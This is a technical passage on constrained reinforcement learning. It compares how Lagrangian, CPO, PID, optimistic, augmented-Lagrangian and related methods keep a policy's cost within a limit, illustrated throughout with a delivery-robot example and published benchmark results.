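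Under plain gradient descent, dividing the objective by 1 + λ is equivalent to lowering the learning rate by the same factor. This isn't true under Adam, which largely cancels any constant factor in the gradient, so an engineer who wants smaller policy steps at high λ should lower the learning rate instead.

The right η also depends on the units of reward and cost. If a designer multiplies all rewards by 100, the right multiplier becomes 100 times larger, and the old η is far too small. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, introduced a rescaling that makes tuning independent of the relative scales of reward and cost. One way to do this is to multiply the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's length to the cost gradient's, so that the two have equal weight at λ = 1. But a cost gradient close to zero is mostly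 noise, and the rescaling amplifies it. The multiplier also no longer measures how much reward a unit of cost is worth in the original units.

PPO is on-policy, meaning it learns only from episodes collected by the current policy and then discards them. The cost measured in those episodes is therefore an up-to-date estimate for the policy the multiplier has to correct. Replay-based methods such as DDPG reuse stored experience, which usually reduces the number of environment steps needed, but stored episodes record the costs of earlier policies. A replay-based loop therefore has to run some fresh episodes for the multiplier update or rely on the cost critic, whose errors can keep the policy over the cost limit, as a later section explains. Chen and colleagues' learning-rate rules matched or beat the best constant rate with both PPO-Lagrangian and DDPG-Lagrangian.

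### Constrained Policy Optimization

PPO-Lagrangian can violate the limit for many rounds while λ builds up. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, an algorithm meant to keep every policy during training close to the limit by solving a small constrained problem at each update.

It starts from an exact formula for the difference in cost between a new policy π′ and the current policy π:

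J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = (1/(1 − γ)) · average of A_C(s,a)

Here A_C is the current policy's cost advantage, while the average is over states and actions that the new policy would visit. Nobody has data on those states before trying the new policy. CPO therefore averages over the current policy's states and takes only the actions from the new policy. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this substitute as a valid first-order approximation, because it has the right value and the right gradient at the current policy. It becomes less accurate as the new policy moves away, so CPO limits the size of the move:

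maximise the average of A_R(s,a)

subject to J_C(π) + (1/(1 − γ)) · average of A_C(s,a) ≤ d

and average KL divergence between the new and current policies ≤ δ

The KL divergence measures how far apart the two policies' action probabilities are, and the policies within distance δ form the trust region. For a network with many parameters, CPO simplifies the problem again by treating reward and cost as linear in the parameter change x, and the divergence as quadratic. The solution moves the parameters along H⁻¹(g − νb), where g and b are the gradients of reward and cost, and the matrix H describes how parameter changes affect the action probabilities.

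The number ν serves the same purpose as the multiplier, but CPO recomputes it at every update, so it has no starting value or step size to tune and no delay while it grows. If no policy in the trust region appears to meet the limit, CPO uses that update only to reduce cost, regardless of reward.

Achiam and colleagues prove that an exact solution of the constrained problem has a cost of at most

d + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1 − γ)²

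where ε_C is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. With γ = 0.99, the common setting δ = 0.01, and ε_C = 0.1, the permitted excess is 140. That is more than the largest possible discounted total, 100 for costs of at most 1 per step, so the bound rules nothing out. Bringing the excess down to 1 would need a δ about 20,000 times smaller.

Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that provably keeps every policy within the cost limit if the first policy is feasible. It adds to the predicted cost a safety margin that grows with the divergence between the old and new policies. At discount factors near 1, the margin grows so quickly that the policy would hardly change, so they replaced it with the trust region.

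CPO can exceed the cost limit because the state distribution shifts, the linear approximation has errors, and the algorithm estimates every quantity from a finite sample. It also doesn't correct for a consistent error. Suppose the limit is 25 and the approximation always predicts a cost 3 units too low. CPO aims for 25 and gets 28. At the next update it measures the excess, aims for 25 again, and gets 28 again. A Lagrange multiplier would keep rising as long as the measured cost stayed above 25.

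Published results fit this account, though they don't isolate the cause. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, a benchmark page for an open-source library, reports final costs at a limit of 25. CPO's average cost was under the limit on all six velocity tasks but over it on all eight navigation tasks, where it ranged from 28.84 to 48.92. Of the multiplier methods, RCPO was over the limit on six of the eight navigation tasks and PPO-Lagrangian on five. Belouadah and colleagues used the same library and measured smaller excesses for CPO, with costs between 25.0 and 33.3 on four navigation tasks. The size of the excess therefore depends on the details of the experiment.

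### Switching and projecting

Other methods separate the reward and cost steps. The simplest rule is to measure the cost, then take a reward step if it is within the limit and a cost step if it isn't. This needs no multiplier, but the ratio of cost steps to reward steps plays a similar role. If training stays near a good policy while taking one cost step for every two reward steps of the same step size, the result is like a multiplier of 0.5. Switching reacts immediately to a violation, but the policy repeatedly crosses the limit.

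*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020), or PCPO, takes a reward step inside the trust region and then moves to the nearest policy that appears to meet the cost limit. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) argues that this projection improves stability but holds back reward. In the Ant velocity runs by Belouadah and colleagues, PCPO earned a reward of 1,729 and CPO earned 3,056, both within the limit. The same paper proposes C-TRPO, which reshapes the trust region so that it contains only safe policies. Updates near the limit then tend to move parallel to it. If the policy does become unsafe, C-TRPO switches to reducing cost alone. Like the other methods, C-TRPO relies on estimated costs, and it exceeded the limit on three of four navigation tasks in tests by Belouadah and colleagues.

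### Lyapunov updates: a price that changes within the episode

Lyapunov methods raise and lower the price of cost at every step of an episode. They keep a running total called a virtual queue:

Z ← max(0, Z + cost of this step − allowance per step)

The allowance is the episode's budget divided by its length, and Z is the weight on cost at the next step. The name comes from the Lyapunov function Z²/2, whose growth the method tries to limit. The formula is almost the same as the multiplier update, but the method applies it thousands of times per episode. The policy takes Z as an input, much as in the state augmentation of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues.

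Jeong, Ko and Hong (2026), in *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?*, compared multiplier methods with queue methods in a simulated mobile network where 3 base stations and 20 users were all learning agents. Each base station could be active for at most 60 percent of 10,000 time slots, and each user had a budget for switching stations. The queue methods trained for 10 episodes. The multiplier methods needed 70 in most cases, because their multipliers change only between episodes. With three of four reward designs, the two approaches showed no statistically significant difference in service quality. With the fourth, the queue penalty was too weak relative to the reward, and service was much worse.

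Queue methods performed poorly when budgets were tight or episodes short. With the activity budget cut to 50 percent, the network had no active station in 17 to 23 percent of slots under queue methods, compared with 6 to 7 percent with multipliers. A queue starts each episode at zero, so a station can use up much of its budget before the penalty has any effect. If being active is worth 400 and the queue grows by 0.4 per active slot, a controller that considers only the current slot stays on for 1,000 slots. Multiplying the queue penalty by 8 shortens this to 125. In the experiment, the same change cut the share of slots without service from 17.2 to 8.4 percent for one queue method.

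Neither approach kept individual episodes within budget. Jeong and colleagues enforced the budgets by blocking any action that would exceed them. When they removed this block, at least 96 percent of test episodes went over an energy or switching budget under every learned method.

### CSPO: a correction scaled to the cost gradient

Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO), the method that Belouadah and colleagues propose, keeps the multiplier but adds an immediate correction whenever cost is over the limit. Let g be the excess cost and ‖∇g‖ the length of its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. To first order, the shortest parameter change that removes the excess has length g/‖∇g‖. CSPO builds this into the objective, which amounts to using the multiplier

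λ + α · g / ‖∇g‖²

while g is positive, and plain λ otherwise. The setting α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the excess that the correction aims to remove. With an excess of 10 and α = 0.3, a gradient of length 5 adds 0.12 to the multiplier, and a gradient of length 1 adds 3. The correction is strong where cost responds weakly to parameter changes and gentle where a large step might overshoot. It vanishes for feasible policies, so it doesn't move the solutions of the original problem.

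Belouadah and colleagues tested CSPO on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five random seeds each. The table shows reward and cost at a limit of 25 for five tasks, and the average number of rounds each multiplier method took to get back under the limit after a violation.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian: reward, cost | CPO: reward, cost | CSPO: reward, cost | Rounds to recover: PPO-Lagrangian, CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
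| PointGoal | 21.78, 22.0 | 22.58, 26.9 | 23.79, 23.7 | 7.1, 3.1 |
| PointButton | 9.05, 24.1 | 7.02, 25.0 | 10.15, 24.4 | 5.1, 3.7 |
| CarGoal | 27.70, 26.8 | 26.67, 27.4 | 27.11, 24.0 | 7.2, 4.2 |
| CarButton | 0.52, 25.8 | 0.85, 33.3 | 0.70, 23.4 | 11.8, 4.5 |
| Ant velocity | 3,134, 24.3 | 3,056, 19.6 | 3,232, 24.5 | 14.0, 5.2 |

CSPO recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian on all nine tasks and kept its final average cost under the limit on each. On PointButton, though, it broke the limit more often, averaging 104 violations per run against 83 for PPO-Lagrangian. On the HalfCheetah velocity task, it earned a reward of 2,008, while FOCOPS, an older first-order method, earned 2,871 within the limit.

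The gradient scaling may explain only part of the faster recovery. APPO, an augmented Lagrangian method that adds a correction without this scaling, recovered in 4.1 to 5.2 rounds on the five tasks in the table and was faster than CSPO on Ant. CSPO also used an α of 0.3 for navigation tasks and 0.85 for velocity tasks. A version that set α automatically kept to the cost limit about as well but didn't consistently earn more reward. Belouadah and colleagues warn that the scaling becomes less effective when costs are rare or change abruptly, because the estimated cost gradient is noisy.

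## When the policy and the multiplier oscillate

A method that recovers quickly from a violation may still break the limit again a few rounds later. In many runs of PPO-Lagrangian, cost climbs above the limit, the multiplier rises, cost drops below the limit, the multiplier falls, and the cycle repeats. Stooke and colleagues saw such oscillations, or an overshoot that was slow to settle, in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried. In one task, a four-legged robot with 12 joints had to press buttons under a cost limit of 200. Its cost and multiplier oscillated throughout training, with the multiplier a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. In a run like this, whether the last iterate (the final policy) is feasible depends on when training stops.

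Published learning curves can hide this oscillation because they usually average several runs that oscillate out of phase. In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz et al. (2023) trained a simulated walker to walk while keeping its height under a limit. The average over random seeds looked stable, but in a single run the walker alternated between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground.

### The delivery robot in a loop

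The delivery robot, whose best policy takes the short route on one trip in four, is a simple example of this oscillation. Suppose that at each update the robot picks the better route for the current multiplier, or the long route if they tie, and the multiplier then changes by 0.1 × (cost − 1).

| Multiplier | Policy | Cost | Cost minus limit | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | short route every time | 4 | +3 | 1.2 |
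| 1.2 | long route every time | 0 | −1 | 1.1 |
| 1.1 | long route every time | 0 | −1 | 1.0 |
| 1.0 | long route every time (tie) | 0 | −1 | 0.9 |

The cycle then repeats. Over the four updates, the average cost is 1 and the average reward is 7, the same as the best policy's, but none of the four policies is the best one. If training stops at the first row, the robot crosses the square on every trip, at four times the permitted cost, and if it stops at any other row, the robot never crosses it, even though the limit allows some crossings.

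A smaller step size doesn't help. At 0.01, the multiplier stays between 0.99 and 1.02, but the robot still switches between the same two policies. Ordinary training fixes whichever policy the robot has when training ends. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead made use of a similar cycle in their state-augmented policy by continuing to update the multiplier after training.

### Two explanations of the same cycle

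While the multiplier stays above zero, it is a running total of past violations, scaled by the step size. It therefore rises while cost is over the limit, even if cost is falling fast, and peaks just as cost returns to the limit. The penalty is then strongest when the policy no longer needs correcting, so cost keeps falling. In the other half of the cycle, as *SGPC* (2026) describes, the multiplier drops once the policy is feasible, reward dominates the objective again, and the policy may drift back over the limit. Control engineers call a correction based on a running total integral control, and the multiplier's quarter-cycle lag behind cost is typical of a badly tuned integral controller. The oscillation gets worse when a network learns a separate multiplier for each state, according to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

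Platt and Barr (1987), in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, analysed these dynamics for neural networks long before anyone applied them to safe reinforcement learning. Let x stand for the policy's parameters, f for the function to minimise (here, minus the reward) and g for the excess of cost over the limit. If x follows the gradient of the Lagrangian and the multiplier grows at the rate αg, then x obeys

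ẍ + Aẋ + αg∇g = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

This is the equation of a weight on a spring. The last term acts as the spring, pulling the excess back to zero, and A acts as friction. If A is positive definite, so that there is friction in every direction, the swings die out and the cost settles at the limit. A depends on how sharply reward and cost curve as the parameters change. For the delivery robot, both are linear in p, the probability of taking the short route, so A is zero and p swings indefinitely.

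Stooke and colleagues raised the multiplier's step size on another task for the four-legged robot and found that the oscillations became shorter and smaller, and finally disappeared. But the robot also earned less reward, because at high step sizes the multiplier kept jumping between very low and very high values, which left fewer updates for learning the task.

Game theory offers a second explanation. Let x now be p − 1/4 and y be λ − 1, the distances of the policy and the multiplier from their best values. The robot's Lagrangian then simplifies to

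L = 7 − 4xy

Training changes x to raise L and changes y to lower it. At the saddle point, where x and y are both zero, neither change brings any gain. From anywhere else, the combined gradient step is at right angles to the line to the saddle point, so (x, y) circles it. Because the step is finite, it also ends slightly further out. With a step size of 0.05 for both x and y, the distance from the saddle point grows by 2 percent per step and nearly doubles with each circuit, until p reaches 0 or 1.

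The Lagrangian 7 − 4xy is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each variable when the other is fixed. Every CMDP has a bilinear Lagrangian when the policy is described by its occupancy measure, because reward and cost are both linear in that measure. The policy and the multiplier therefore tend to circle in CMDPs generally, although the curvature of a policy network may dampen or worsen this.

The tendency to oscillate is weakest when the cost limit is close to the lowest or highest cost that any policy can reach, because either cost or reward then dominates the objective. Moskovitz and colleagues found that the limits commonly used with the Real-World RL Suite, a popular benchmark, were this extreme and had been chosen to avoid oscillations. A smooth run at such a limit is weak evidence of how the same algorithm would behave at a moderate one.

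### What a guarantee about averages leaves out

Proofs of average-iterate convergence show that the mean occupancy measure and the mean multiplier, taken over all iterations, together approach a saddle point. This follows from a classical result about games in which both players use no-regret methods, such as gradient descent, whose average score approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. The classical result doesn't imply last-iterate convergence, which requires the current policy and multiplier to approach a saddle point themselves.

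The robot's cycle meets the average guarantee exactly but never produces an acceptable policy, because its violations cancel over four updates (+3 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 0). A theorem that bounds the average of "cost minus limit" therefore allows large violations, as long as enough overcautious policies offset them. Stooke and colleagues prevent this cancellation by setting negative excesses to zero before summing. By their measure, the robot accumulates 3 units of violation every four updates for as long as training lasts.

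Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, add that a purely asymptotic proof doesn't help much either, because it allows any amount of oscillation within a finite run. They also consider methods hard to tune when the multiplier must be updated much more slowly than the policy.

Averaging a neural network's parameters over training doesn't recover the convergence guarantee, because the network's output is not linear in its parameters. Moskovitz and colleagues tested this on a problem with two states, where one action earned all the reward and the agent was allowed to choose it at most half the time. When they stored the policy as a table, its average over training converged even though the current policy oscillated, but averaging a neural network's parameters failed.

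### PID control

Stooke and colleagues leave the policy update alone and change how the multiplier responds to cost. With Δ for the latest excess, J_C − d, their rule is

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·D)

I is the running total of Δ, which the algorithm keeps at or above zero. D is the increase in cost since the previous round, or zero if cost fell. The constants K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of the proportional, integral and derivative terms of PID control. The rule reduces to the standard multiplier when K_P and K_D are zero.

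The proportional term responds to a violation at once and fades as cost comes back down, so the penalty weakens before cost crosses the limit. In the spring equation it adds K_P∇g∇gᵀ to A, which is friction along the direction in which cost changes. The derivative term can act while cost is still under the limit but rising. The integral term is still needed because without it the multiplier would be zero whenever cost equalled the limit. The delivery robot needs a multiplier of 1, which a proportional term of strength 0.5 alone would produce only at a cost of 3.

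Platt and Barr's convergence condition still applies with the extra damping, but Stooke and colleagues left a rigorous analysis of the three constants to later work. On the button task, adding a proportional term damped the oscillations at all four limits they tried, from 50 to 200, and a derivative term removed the initial overshoot. They had to smooth the cost measurements used in both terms because single batches are noisy. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces PID with a controller that continually estimates other influences on cost and compensates for them. The PID and standard updates are special cases of its update. It has been tested only in simulation so far.

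A steady cost curve doesn't guarantee a good policy. Ding and colleagues compared four methods on a small problem and found that PID barely oscillated but was "highly sub-optimal" in reward. A standard primal-dual method oscillated and ended with an infeasible policy. All four methods used a step size of 0.1, so the test doesn't show how much reward a carefully tuned PID controller would have achieved.

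### Optimistic updates

An optimistic method extrapolates. It assumes that the gradient will change by as much again as it did last time, and replaces the current gradient with twice the current one minus the previous one. For the multiplier this gives

λ ← max(0, λ + η(2Δₖ − Δₖ₋₁))

where Δₖ is the excess cost in round k. The policy update extrapolates its estimates of each action's value in the same way. This bends the path inwards. With the same step size of 0.05 that sent the delivery robot spiralling outwards, the distance from the saddle point shrinks by about 2 percent per step and roughly halves with each circuit.

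Moskovitz and colleagues prove that it isn't enough in general to make only the multiplier optimistic and keep an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm for the policy. In the delivery robot example, the multiplier changes by ηΔₖ + η(Δₖ − Δₖ₋₁), which is integral and proportional control of equal strength. With small steps, the robot spirals inwards only if the proportional term is stronger than the integral one. At equal strength, the proportional term just offsets the outward drift, so the robot keeps circling. On the button task, Stooke and colleagues set the proportional term a hundred times higher than the integral one.

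Moskovitz and colleagues' method, ReLOAD, makes both the policy and multiplier updates optimistic. They prove last-iterate convergence for step sizes below one half when the algorithm works directly on occupancy measures, but they have no proof for policy networks. The network version keeps a copy of the previous critic to compare old and new value estimates on the same states. It also needs a trust region, without which it failed to converge even on the two-state problem.

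ReLOAD was tested on a game in which a paddle catches falling balls but may spend only a short time on the left side of the screen. The standard method alternated between catching every ball but staying too long on the left, and ignoring the balls that fell there. ReLOAD learned to wait on the right until the last moment. With ReLOAD, the height-limited walker learned to walk on its knees. On five control tasks chosen because standard agents oscillate on them, ReLOAD ended with a higher score (reward minus a penalty for exceeding the limit) than the standard multiplier method, PID control and a fixed multiplier set to its estimated best value.

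OPG-PD, one of two algorithms from Ding and colleagues, applies optimism to policies stored as tables. Each round takes a prediction step and then a real step that uses the gradient at the predicted point. Its distance from the set of optimal solutions shrinks by at least a constant factor per round, the fastest kind of guarantee among the methods here. The proof assumes a strictly feasible policy, a positive chance of starting in every state, and that all optimal policies visit the states equally often. It also requires a step size no larger than (1 − γ)³ divided by four times the number of actions, and sometimes smaller. With γ = 0.99 and four actions, this limit is about 0.00000006, and the constant factor would be extremely close to 1. In the experiment with a step size of 0.1, OPG-PD barely oscillated and earned the most reward of the four methods, so much larger steps than the theorem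 allows may work in practice.

### Regularisation

The second algorithm, RPG-PD, adds friction to both updates. The policy receives an entropy bonus with factor τ, which gives the reward the curvature that the delivery robot's problem lacks. The multiplier gradually leaks away:

λ ← (1 − ητ)λ + ηΔ

The algorithm then clips the result to between zero and a fixed maximum. With both changes there is exactly one saddle point, and Ding and colleagues prove that the current policy and multiplier approach it.

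At that saddle point, cost is slightly above the limit if λ is positive, because the multiplier stops changing when Δ = τλ. With τ = 0.1, the delivery robot would settle at a cost of about 1.10 instead of 1. A smaller τ reduces the error but also the friction. The designer can instead train against a slightly lower limit, and Ding and colleagues prove that a suitable margin exists when the target accuracy is fine enough.

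The number of updates RPG-PD needs to bring the last policy within ε of both the best reward and the limit grows like 1/ε⁶, apart from a logarithmic factor, so halving the error takes at least 64 times as many updates. In the four-method comparison, its early oscillations died out, and it ended within the limit with slightly less reward than OPG-PD.

### The augmented Lagrangian

Another way to add curvature is to penalise the square of the violation. The augmented Lagrangian method dates from 1969 and remains a standard tool of constrained optimisation. For a single limit, the policy maximises

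J_R − (β/2) · max(0, Δ + λ/β)²

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This makes the effective price of a unit of cost λ + βΔ, or zero if that is negative, so the price responds as soon as the policy's cost changes. It has the same form as a PI controller's multiplier. The main difference is that the algorithm nearly solves the policy problem before it changes λ:

λ ← λ + (β/2) · max(Δ, −λ/β)

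For the delivery robot, the squared term breaks the tie between mixtures. With β = 1 and λ = 0, the best policy takes the short route half the time, at a cost of 2. The multiplier then moves to 0.5, and the best policy's cost drops to 1.5. The next update lowers the cost to 1.25, and the excess over the limit keeps halving with each update. The policies approach the one-in-four mixture without overshooting.

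*Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the last policy comes within ε of the best reward and of meeting every limit after on the order of 1/ε² multiplier updates. Successive policy problems must be solved more and more accurately, which brings the total to the order of 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations, about the same as for RPG-PD. Unlike RPG-PD's guarantee, this one covers several limits at once and doesn't require the policy to give every action a minimum probability. It holds for policies stored as tables and for log-linear policies, a simple class that scores each action by a weighted sum of hand-built features, provided the features describe the problem well enough. A large β enforces the limit more strictly but makes each policy problem harder to solve numerically.

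The first tests of the augmented Lagrangian method used a small grid world, with settings chosen by a systematic search. With tabular policies, the augmented Lagrangian and RPG-PD both converged smoothly, while ReLOAD converged after rapid early oscillations. With log-linear policies, the augmented Lagrangian converged reliably, while ReLOAD and RPG-PD did poorly. But PPO-Lagrangian, which lacks the method's guarantee, did about as well as the augmented Lagrangian. On Safety-Gymnasium's continuous control tasks, the method performed comparably to PPO-Lagrangian and CPO. Its advantage so far is mostly its proof, which doesn't extend to the neural networks used in the Safety-Gymnasium tests.

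### Penalties that start before the limit

*SGPC* argues that a stable method has to keep up some pressure after the policy becomes feasible. A barrier penalty does this without any running total. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, subtract a penalty whose logarithmic shape makes the price of a unit of cost equal to

1 / (k · (d − J_C))

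while cost is safely below the limit. The price rises as the remaining allowance shrinks. Once it reaches k, just below the limit, it stays there, because an unbounded price would make training unstable. They also add a small exploration bonus, active only near the limit, for actions that strongly affect cost.

Without the bonus and with k = 10, the delivery robot settles where the multiplier equals 1, at a cost of 0.9 and a reward of 6.9. The reward loss of 0.1 equals 1/k. Yang and colleagues prove that in general this loss is at most 1/k per limit, plus a term for the exploration bonus. A larger k reduces the loss but makes the penalty more abrupt. The multiplier cannot exceed k, so the method also fails to keep the cost within the limit on a task that needs a larger multiplier.

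They compared the method with six others on four velocity tasks, with limits set at half the cost of an unconstrained agent. On all four, it earned the highest reward of any method that stayed within the limit. On HalfCheetah, it earned a reward of 3,747 at a cost of 432 under a limit of 450, while a multiplier method earned 3,303 at a cost of 515. The limits ranged from 250 to 465, at least ten times the usual 25, so the results may not carry over to strict limits, where a policy has less room to stay below the limit.

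### Smoothed multiplier responses

In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) note that, for a fixed policy, the multiplier that minimises the Lagrangian jumps from zero to the largest permitted value as cost crosses the limit. Engineers call this all-or-nothing response "bang-bang". Gradient updates avoid the jump only by responding slowly, which makes the multiplier lag behind the cost.

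Their method, SDLA, computes a new multiplier from each batch of episodes:

λ = b(c + m − d)

with the result clipped between zero and a maximum. Here c is the average cost of the batch, and b sets the strength of the response. The term m is a second average that gives more weight to episodes with a high reward after subtracting λ times their cost. Because training makes such episodes more likely, m gives a rough indication of where cost is heading. It depends on λ itself, so the algorithm finds the multiplier by a short numerical search.

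If every episode has the same cost, then m = c and the multiplier becomes positive once cost passes half the limit. With a limit of 25 and b = 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5 at a cost of 20 and 2.5 at the limit. Like a purely proportional controller, this rule keeps no record of past errors, so it cannot correct a lasting one. In this simplified case, a task that needs a multiplier of 1 would settle at a cost of 17.5, and one that needs 4 would settle at 32.5.

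Yu and colleagues prove last-iterate convergence for policies stored as tables and trained with an entropy bonus, provided the policy and the multiplier respond weakly enough to each other. A smaller b makes this condition easier to satisfy but loosens the bound on the final violation. The policy is exactly optimal for the entropy-regularised problem only if b matches a value that depends on the unknown best multiplier. The choice of b mattered little in a test that varied it from 0.1 to infinity, where every final cost was under 25 and reward varied by less than 4 percent.

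On the Ant velocity task, PPO with SDLA exceeded the limit in 6.7 percent of logged updates, compared with 38.7 percent for PPO-Lagrangian, with almost the same reward. On Walker2d, the figures were 13.0 percent with SDLA and 41.7 percent for PPO-Lagrangian. SDLA's multiplier changed about ten times as much per update as PPO-Lagrangian's on both tasks, so a rapidly changing multiplier is not necessarily a problem. A variant with a fixed early threshold instead of the adaptive rule exceeded the limit in 24.8 percent of updates on Ant, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from adapting to the current batch.

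SDLA also met the cost limit in all 18 settings of HASARD, a benchmark of first-person visual tasks, and in each setting it earned the most reward of any method that met the limit. Part of that lead probably has causes other than how the multiplier moved. In one setting SDLA earned 19.46, while PPO with no cost limit earned 9.68. A limit can only lower the best achievable reward, so PPO must have been stuck at a poor policy, and it has no multiplier that could have caused this.

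## When the limit stays broken after training settles

A run can stop oscillating and still end with its cost over the limit. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) points out that, with neural networks, the multiplier method doesn't guarantee that even the average cost meets the limit.

The ordinary update adds η × (measured cost − d) to the multiplier λ, so a positive λ stops changing only when the measured cost equals the limit d. If λ is steady but the policy's true cost still exceeds d, either the measured cost is wrong or something other than cost is keeping λ from rising. If λ keeps rising but the cost doesn't fall, the limit may be impossible to meet.

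### Underestimated costs

Suppose the delivery robot's cost estimates are always 20 percent too low. Training settles when the estimated cost equals the limit of 1, so the true cost is 1.25. The robot then takes the short route on 31 percent of trips instead of 25 percent and earns 7.25, more than any feasible policy can. The training curves look fine, with the estimated cost at the limit and λ flat. The excess shows up only when someone runs fresh episodes and adds up their costs.

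PPO-Lagrangian is less vulnerable to this error because it updates λ with costs from fresh episodes. If its critic underestimated costs by 20 percent, λ would settle at 1.25 instead of 1, and the average cost would still be 1. Replay-based methods that update λ from the cost critic lack this protection.

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* why the error is usually an underestimate. When λ is positive, training pushes the policy towards actions with a low estimated cost, so it favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and each estimate is independently 8 or 12 with equal probability. The lower of the two estimates is 8 three times out of four, so it averages 9. The critic also learns from its own estimates for later states, so the bias can build up. Replayed experience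 from older policies makes these errors larger.

To measure the bias, Wu and colleagues added a multiplier to soft actor-critic (SAC), a replay-based algorithm. During training they ran the current policy for 100 episodes and compared the average discounted cost with the critic's estimate. On both example tasks the critic severely underestimated cost, and the policy often broke the limit. An equally large error in the reward estimates might have done little harm, since reward estimates only need to rank actions correctly, whereas the multiplier update compares the estimated cost with a fixed limit.

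Their remedy, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), trains several cost critics on the same data from different starting weights and uses a deliberately high estimate:

mean of the critics' estimates + k · their standard deviation

If the robot's critics averaged 20 percent too low, with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the true cost, k = 1 would halve the error and lower the final cost to 1.11, and k = 2 would remove the error. But critics that learn from the same data can share a bias that their disagreement doesn't reveal. On PointButton2, where costs are rare and hard to learn, CAL's estimate did not exceed the true cost early in training.

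CAL also uses the augmented Lagrangian, which steadies the policy. The agent then gathers more data around one kind of behaviour, the critics' estimates for that behaviour converge, and the safety margin shrinks. In tests with k set to 0, the agent broke the limit far more often and never settled on a feasible policy on PointButton2 or CarButton1. Setting k too high reduced reward.

Wu and colleagues also tried CAL on an advertising platform, where its conservative estimate helped but left many violations. The policy bid on behalf of 47,244 advertisers and could change only once a week. In the first week, it violated the advertisers' return-on-investment targets at a rate of 30.6 percent, about the same as four other methods. By the fourth week, its rate was 17.3 percent, compared with 19.5 to 23.1 percent for the others, and it brought in more than twice as much in payments as they did.

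Another remedy, used in *Safety Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control* (2024), is to guide the policy with one cost critic and update λ with a separate cost estimator.

### A critic trained on a moving target

RCPO trains a single critic on a mixed objective, r − λc, which changes with λ. For the delivery robot, the short route is worth 6.4 at λ = 0.9 but only 5.6 at λ = 1.1. If λ has risen to 1.1 but the critic still values the short route at 6.4, above the long route's 6, the robot keeps crossing the square. Separate reward and cost critics would store 10 and 4 for the short route, which are correct at any λ.

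Yang, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Why Dedicated Critics*, call this problem target drift. They prove that changes in the multipliers bias a mixed critic, and that using separate critics for the reward and each cost avoids this bias. In their simulated power system with several limits, the version with separate critics met the limits, while the version with a mixed critic did not.

A mixed critic can catch up once its multipliers stop changing, so drift matters most when they keep changing for a long time. This is more likely with several limits, because a change in any one multiplier shifts the critic's target. A jump in the critic's prediction error whenever a multiplier changes is a sign of this drift.

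Huang, Yang and Wang (2026) ran a closely related comparison in *Physics-Informed Graph-Based Safe RL with Constraint-Specific Critics for Community Battery Coordination*. Their agent controls shared batteries on a simulated grid and has to keep voltages within 5 percent of nominal without overloading the lines. They trained one version with a single critic for all three costs and another with a separate critic for each, leaving the rest of the method unchanged.

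| Grid | Cost critics | Voltage violation (thousandths of nominal) | Line overload (thousandths of a percent) | Operating cost (Australian dollars per day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 connection points | one combined | 0.52 | 1.20 | 1,409 |
| 33 connection points | three separate | 0.25 | 1.13 | 1,382 |
| 69 connection points | one combined | 0.88 | 1.28 | 3,118 |
| 69 connection points | three separate | 0.52 | 1.15 | 3,061 |

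Separate critics cut the average voltage violation by about half on the smaller grid and by 41 percent on the larger one. The differences in line overload and operating cost are within the variation between runs. The comparison supports using separate critics, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from avoiding drift, because a combined critic also hides which limit the grid is breaking.

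### A multiplier held down by a cap or a leak

Many programs cap λ to keep training stable. With a cap of 0.8, the delivery robot values the short route at 10 − 0.8 × 4 = 6.8 and the long route at 6. It takes the short route on every trip, at four times the permitted cost, however long training lasts. This failure is easy to spot because λ stays at its maximum while cost stays over the limit. Any cap above 1 would fix it. In general, the bound from Slater's condition gives a safe cap.

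A leak is harder to notice. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Feasible Lyapunov Actor Penalty for Soft Actor Critic*, update the multiplier by

λ ← max(0, (1 − βε)λ + βg)

where g is the excess over the limit as a fraction of the limit, β is the step size and ε sets the leak. The multiplier can never exceed the largest g divided by ε, so it needs no cap. But a positive λ stops changing only when

g = ελ

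The cost therefore settles at d(1 + ελ), which is above the limit whenever the limit matters. With ε = 0.1, the delivery robot ends 10 percent over the limit, as it did under RPG-PD. If the short route's reward were 26 instead of 10, the robot would need λ = 5 and would end 50 percent over. So the remaining violation is largest on tasks where breaking the limit increases reward the most.

Kushwaha and Biron call such a constraint elastic and compare it to a quadratic penalty. An engineer who needs the limit to hold can reduce ε, but the multiplier may then grow larger.

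### A limit that no policy can meet

Suppose the delivery robot's long route cost 2 instead of 0. The lowest possible cost would then be 2, so no policy could meet the limit of 1. Once λ exceeds 2, the robot takes the long route every time but is still over the limit, so λ never stops growing. With a step size of 0.1, λ gains at least 0.1 at every update and passes 100 within 1,000 updates.

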